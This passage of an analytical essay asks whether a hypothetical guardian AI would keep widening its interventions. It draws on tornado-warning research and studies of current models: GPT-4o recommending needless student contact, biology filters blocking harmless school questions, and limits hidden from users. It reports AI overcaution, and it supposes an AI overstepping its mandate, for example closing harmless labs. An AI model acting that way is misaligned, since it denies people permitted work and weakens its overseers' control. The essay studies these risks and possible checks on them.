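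This happened the year after one of the deadliest tornado seasons in American history. In May 2011 a single tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. Joplin had a warning, but when the service interviewed survivors, it found that most had waited for further signs of danger before taking shelter, partly because they had heard the sirens so often. The Connelly case seems to have made councils readier to go to court, but the Joplin disaster drew attention to the harm that false alarms might do as well as to the harm of missing a tornado.

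A service that aims only to prevent deaths, and ignores the time people waste on false alarms, could therefore still have a reason to warn less often. Suppose it warns of 75% of tornadoes and 40% of people respond, so 30% of those in danger take shelter. If it raises its threshold, it might warn of only 60% of tornadoes, but if people trust the warnings more and 55% respond, 33% take shelter.

Whether people ignore warnings after false alarms is less certain. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. They inferred that people in those areas had responded less to warnings, but they did not measure behaviour.

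Surveys have given mixed results on whether people respond less to tornado warnings where false alarms are more common. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found no such relationship. The residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their impressions had little to do with their county's actual record. Those who believed false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to say they would take shelter.

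So the false alarm effect may be weak, or limited to some places. Forecasters who believe in it could still hold back on warnings, because they set the threshold partly by what they expect the public to do.

A guardian would have this reason for restraint only where it relied on other people's cooperation. If it asked laboratories to report their accidents, needless closures might lead them to hide accidents, and it would miss more real threats. A guardian that could watch every lab and lock the doors itself would lose little if the labs distrusted it.

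### When threats become rarer

The psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed that people may widen what they count as a threat even if they lose nothing from either kind of error. In the first experiment of *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), participants saw 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end throughout for one group, while the share fell from half to 6% for the other. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

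The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they asked participants to be consistent and paid them for it. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common, with people calling fewer of the borderline dots blue.

Two further experiments used judgements closer to a guardian's. In one, participants judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, participants began to see neutral faces as threats. In the other, participants acted as an ethics committee for 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject innocuous ones.

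Rarer threats should have the opposite effect on a decision-maker with ambiguous evidence. When the share of real threats falls from 50% to 6%, the odds against a threat rise from even to about 16 to 1, so the evidence needs to be about sixteen times stronger to justify the same response. The comparison with the dots isn't exact, because a dot's colour is in plain view and only the meaning of "blue" is in doubt. But a guardian also faces doubts about meaning, for instance when it decides what counts as an engineered pandemic.

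Later experiments reproduced the effect and found conditions that remove it. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Wanyi Lyu and colleagues found that people widened the category without feedback on their answers. With it, they became more reluctant to report rare items and missed more of them. Levari argued in *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2022) that people judge each item by its place among those they have recently seen. If the most threatening faces disappear, the mildly threatening ones become the most threatening that people see.

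A successful guardian might create these conditions itself. Suppose it always investigates the ten most dangerous laboratories in the world and closes those it finds alarming by comparison with the rest. Once it has closed the worst ten, the next ten take their place, although none has become more dangerous. It would keep moving down the list even if it considered the two errors equally bad. It would stop if it judged each lab against a fixed standard, such as a risk of one in a thousand, and not against the labs it had seen most recently.

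An observer who saw a guardian's interventions widen therefore couldn't conclude that unequal error costs were the cause. The timing would help distinguish the explanations. Expansion caused by unequal costs should follow events that make one error look worse, as it did in England after November 2008, whereas expansion caused by rarity should follow a fall in the number of serious threats, without any scare. Both causes could operate at once, since a guardian that closed many labs after a scare would also make dangerous labs rarer.

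### Checks that a guardian might lack

Much of the restraint in these cases came from people other than those who made the first decision. A council can't keep a child from their parents for long without persuading a court. Congress had to vote to keep the expiring sections of the PATRIOT Act, and its members had to face elections. A guardian would face neither check unless its designers built something similar, and a court that relied on the guardian for its facts would be a weaker check than one that could question the parents and social workers itself.

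Budgets restrain people even when they agree that a case is serious. The drop in applications in the spring of 2008 suggests that higher fees and more paperwork can delay interventions, though the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. A fee would hardly restrain a guardian with ample resources. Its overseers could instead give it a fixed number of interventions a year, so that closing a minor lab would use up one it might need later. They would have to allow for emergencies, but a guardian that could declare an emergency itself could easily get around the limit.

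Staff turnover may also help a scare fade. A social worker who joined in 2020 may not remember the newspaper coverage of November 2008, though her training might pass on the same caution. A guardian AI could remember every scare just as clearly for centuries, and its copies would share those memories. That would be useful if it kept the lessons and let the alarm fade, but a guardian that learned mainly from its own past decisions might keep the alarm too.

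Unlike a guardian that closes a lab, forecasters also learn about both kinds of error, because a warning doesn't stop a tornado and they can find out afterwards whether one came. The decline in false alarms after 2012 is good evidence that an institution can tighten its threshold when it sees its mistakes, but weak evidence that a guardian would do so.

Some of the causes of expansion in human institutions might also be missing from a guardian AI. A guardian has no career to protect and no department of officials waiting for a crisis to revive an old plan. Higgs attributes the ratchet largely to interest groups and ambitious politicians who exploit a crisis. These groups and politicians could still try to exploit a guardian. For example, a drug company could report a rival's laboratory as a pandemic risk, and a guardian that took every such report seriously could widen its interventions on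 their behalf.

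## What present AI systems do in doubtful cases

Engineers would probably build a guardian AI from something like today's AI systems, so the way those systems handle doubtful cases may be a better guide than the habits of officials to whether it would lean toward intervening.

A cautious chatbot can refuse a request, such as one to explain how to grow a virus. A system with more power can block what somebody else is doing, or act unasked, for instance by reporting a laboratory to the police. Only blocking and acting unasked resemble a guardian's intervention, because a refusal leaves the person free to look elsewhere. Caution also makes a guardian do more when in doubt, whereas it makes a chatbot do less, so a model that refuses many harmless requests won't necessarily interfere with many harmless projects.

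### Needless calls to students

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o strongly favored intervening in an experiment on student advice. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) gave it the records of 800 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, at four points in their courses. For each student, it had to choose among a tutor's call, extra material, a reminder, a lighter workload and no action. He compared its choices with those of a rule he had written, which also used the student's final result.

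On day 56 the rule called for action on 29.9% of the students. GPT-4o, working from a structured summary of each record, recommended action for 73.5%, so the university would have needlessly contacted at least 43.6% of all the students. Atkinson also tested versions that searched written summaries or queried a database. The table shows how many percentage points each version's rate of recommending action was above or below the rule's.

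| What GPT-4o worked from | Day 14 | Day 28 | Day 56 | Day 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | +26.8 | −9.0 | +28.2 | +27.5 |
| Database | +5.3 | +3.4 | +30.6 | +15.0 |
| Structured summary | +22.9 | +0.1 | +43.6 | +42.9 |

GPT-4o judged the students without seeing its own earlier recommendations, so the larger gaps later in the course are not the drift that the argument for expansion predicts.

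The study has serious weaknesses. Atkinson, its only author, works for the company Verificate, and the paper promotes his own rival decision system. That system agreed with the rule in 95.6% of cases on day 56, but it had learned from examples labelled by nearly the same rule, and he tested its corrected version on different students. The paper also gives two accuracy figures for GPT-4o with the structured summary on day 56, 89.8% and 51.9%. If the model recommended action for 73.5% of the students, the 89.8% figure can't be right, because at least 43.6% of its choices would have been wrong.

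The rule isn't a neutral standard either. A student who on day 56 looked likely to fail but later passed could count as needing no help, though a good adviser might have called. If failing to reach a struggling student is nine times as bad as making a needless call, an adviser should call whenever the chance that a student is struggling is above 10%, and contacting most of the students might have been reasonable. The study doesn't show whether GPT-4o overestimated the students' risk of failing or had a low threshold for acting.

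Atkinson also had an AI judge grade the recommendations. It graded the database version higher than the text-search version, although the database version agreed with the rule less often. He thinks the judge rewarded good prose. An AI reviewer might likewise approve a guardian's needless closure of a lab because the guardian justified it fluently.

The lean toward action was easy to reverse. After seeing the results, Atkinson told the text-search version that most students need no help, gave it examples where the right choice was to do nothing, and made its answers less random. On day 56, it recommended action for too few students, by 5.6 points, whereas before the changes it had recommended action for too many, by 28.2 points. The comparison is rough because the rule's own rate differs between the two tests. Atkinson concludes that a prompt can't reliably control which way the system leans,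 but the changes were followed by a drop in the error of about four fifths. A guardian's mandate could similarly state how rare real threats are.

### Doing nothing in moral dilemmas

Other experiments have found that models lean toward inaction. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4o and three other models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The dilemmas included whether to allow an assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices at work. The models favoured inaction more often than the participants did, even when acting might have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

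Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the researchers traced both biases to training by comparing versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The version tuned to be a chatbot had both biases, but the untuned version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour. If so, training could equally give a guardian AI the opposite bias.

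Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, repeated the test with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version he waits for your word, and in the second he will go ahead unless you stop him. Someone who does nothing in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, which suggests a preference for inaction itself. Someone who acts in both has the opposite bias.

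On average, eight models preferred inaction in both versions of 30% of the pairs (range 6% to 55%) and action in both versions of only 6%. But the researchers had selected dilemmas that divided five AI personas, each following a different moral philosophy. In a random sample from the full pool, the average for inaction was about 17%. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

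The prompt made a large difference. These are averages for the eight models:

| Instructions | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% |
| Reason step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% |
| Answer, then argue the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% |
| Answer, then imagine the reverse situation | 56.7% | 1.3% |

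With step-by-step reasoning, the two biases were about equally common. Larger models also leaned less toward inaction than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the figure was 49% in the smaller version and 11% in the larger. A guardian would presumably be far more capable than any of these models and would reason before deciding, so it may not share their lean toward inaction.

A test of two OpenAI models on the trolley problem suggests the same thing. In this thought experiment, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. According to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of 1,000 requests. The model o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so in 99.2%. It also advised pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley in 40.1% of requests, which GPT-4o never did. But both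 dilemmas are famous, so the models may have drawn partly on what people have written about them.

GPT-4o was one of the models that leaned toward inaction in the study by Cheung and colleagues, but it recommended far too much contact with students. In a supplementary test by Lee and colleagues, it preferred action in both versions 8.7% of the time and inaction in both 6.0% of the time. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also leaned toward action. The same model can evidently lean either way, depending on the task and the wording. Overseers would therefore have to measure a guardian's lean in the kinds of cases it would decide.

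### Filters that block harmless questions

Some developers add separate filters to their models to prevent catastrophic misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that screen both the user's words and the model's answers. Anthropic reports that they blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related queries that the model itself had not refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage successor. Its developers found that it was harder to defeat and needed less computing power, with refusal rates they considered acceptable.

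In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a broad biology filter that passed suspect requests to a less capable model. Anthropic said it expected many false positives in the near term but accepted them because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". This reasoning resembles the second and third steps of the argument for expansion, though here people were deciding which questions an AI would answer. Users whose requests were wrongly flagged still got an answer from the weaker model, so each false positive did less harm than closing a laboratory would.

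The filter affected ordinary questions. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that asking Fable 5 what a prion is triggered a switch to the weaker model. In a small test, seconds0 gave 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43. These included all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, answered all 120.

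*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and on anatomy and pharmacology questions from medical exams. The rates were well above Anthropic's reported average of under 5% of sessions. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the biology filter caused the refusals.

The two sets of figures need not conflict. If one session in 25 is about biology and the filter interrupts all of those sessions and no others, it interrupts only 4% of the total. An average over all users can hide a filter that makes a model nearly useless to one profession. Similarly, a guardian could report that it had stopped only a tiny share of human activity even after closing an entire field of research.

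Systems that catch similar numbers of threats can have very different false positive rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often Claude models refused to assess genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxins and 6.6% of harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no toxins.

If one in a thousand submitted sequences is a toxin, a sequence that Sonnet 5 refuses has about a 0.2% chance of being a toxin, compared with about 1.1% for one that Opus 4.8 refuses. A guardian with a 1% threshold for intervening should act on a refusal from Opus 4.8 but not on one from Sonnet 5. But a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised a danger, because the model may refuse all requests of that type as a matter of policy.

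### Why Anthropic revised its filter

Complaints about Fable 5 began almost immediately. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had just joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic said it was working to reduce false positives in biology. It said approved researchers could use Claude Mythos 5, the unrestricted version, through a separate programme.

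Anthropic updated the biology filter on August 6, about two months after the release. But its help page still listed a large fraction of dual-use queries in virology, toxicology and drug design as blocked, and advised against using the model for professional biology research. The page described the safeguards as intentionally broad.

The revision is some evidence that overly broad interventions get narrowed, because Anthropic worked to reduce needless blocking once the filter had proved too broad. The evidence is weak because Anthropic had expected the high rate of false positives to be temporary and might have revised the filter even if no one had complained. The filter's boundary also remained far from where many biologists wanted it.

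If complaints did have an effect, part of the reason may be that a biologist whose question the filter blocks can pay another company for its model. A researcher whose lab the guardian has closed can't choose a different guardian, and the guardian loses no income by ignoring her. Its designers could try to create similar pressure, for instance by making it pay compensation from a fixed budget for each closure that a review finds needless.

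People can also apply such pressure only if they know that a system has restricted them. Fable 5 originally limited help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these limits visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. The change made it easier for users to identify and challenge mistakes, but it didn't remove the restriction. If a guardian quietly prevented a lab from getting funding, the lab's staff might never learn there was a decision to appeal.

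### Never helping and always preventing

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists a few things the model must never do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These rules limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop other people from making such weapons. Claude can always satisfy them by refusing, though the constitution also states that too much caution has serious downsides.

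A rule never to help with something leaves an AI much less room to widen its interventions than a rule always to prevent it. A chatbot that must never help make a pandemic virus faces a doubtful case only when someone asks for help, and it can't break its rule by leaving a flu lab alone. A guardian that must always prevent pandemics might break its rule by doing so, so it has to consider every lab, journal and university course in the world, whether or not anyone asks.

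The narrower rule can still expand, as Fable 5's refusal to answer school biology questions shows. But biologists can carry on without a chatbot that refuses every question about biology, whereas they may have to stop work altogether if a guardian's duty of prevention expands as far.

A rule against helping can also turn into a duty to prevent. If failing to report a suspicious lab counts as helping it, the chatbot must start looking for suspicious labs. The designers would therefore need to define helping narrowly, for example as providing information or materials.

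A guardian needs some duty of prevention to do its job. But a list of protected activities works like the chatbot's rule, since the guardian can always obey it by leaving those activities alone, even when it thinks this will make a pandemic more likely.

### Models that reason from rules and past cases

Written rules leave doubtful cases for AI systems as they do for judges. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested two legal remedies on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, as a legislature might, and the other was to give the models principles for interpreting them, like those courts use. Both made a panel of AI interpreters agree more often. Agreement doesn't guarantee restraint, though, because every interpreter could agree that a mandate to prevent pandemics covers scientific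 journals.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges. A judge finds patterns in precedents and extends them to a new case, much as a model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. When several answers fit the precedents or training data equally well, the judge or model needs values to choose between those answers. Caputo recommends that developers combine written principles with past cases, and cites research on collecting cases and using them as precedents for AI decisions.

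He draws on two legal theories that might affect a guardian differently. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best justify the law as a whole. A guardian that did this might decide that it had closed labs on a broad principle of protecting public health, and extend its reach a long way at once. But it would also have to explain why it had left other dangerous activities alone. In Sunstein's account, judges reason by analogy between cases, often without agreeing on a deeper theory. A guardian that did this might move in smaller steps and be less likely to notice how far it had gone.

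Expansion depends most on whether one decision shapes later ones, and here the comparison with judges is weaker. A judge's ruling automatically becomes part of the law that later judges consult, but a language model's answer normally has no effect on how it answers the next user, because its training is already complete. The answer becomes something like a precedent only if developers show it to the model again or use it to train a successor.

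Atkinson's corrective prompt included examples of cases where doing nothing was right, and the result suggests that showing a model past cases can strongly affect its decisions. This fits the idea that a guardian would intervene less if it saw a record of its refusals. But he chose the examples himself and made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show what a model would do with its own past decisions.

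No one appears to have published an experiment in which a model sees its own earlier rulings over a long series of borderline cases. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of the fourth step of the argument. Researchers could give the same series of laboratories to three copies of a model. The first would see no earlier rulings, the second would see only its past interventions, and the third would also see its refusals to intervene. If only the second copy kept extending its reach, this would be good evidence that precedent can cause expansion and that recording refusals can prevent it.

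The series would have to be long, perhaps a thousand cases, because during the first hundred decisions a boundary that will eventually stop moving can look much like one that won't. This should be feasible, since Atkinson collected 3,200 recommendations from each version of GPT-4o. Researchers would also have to repeat the series in different orders, in case one unusual lab near the beginning influenced all the later decisions.
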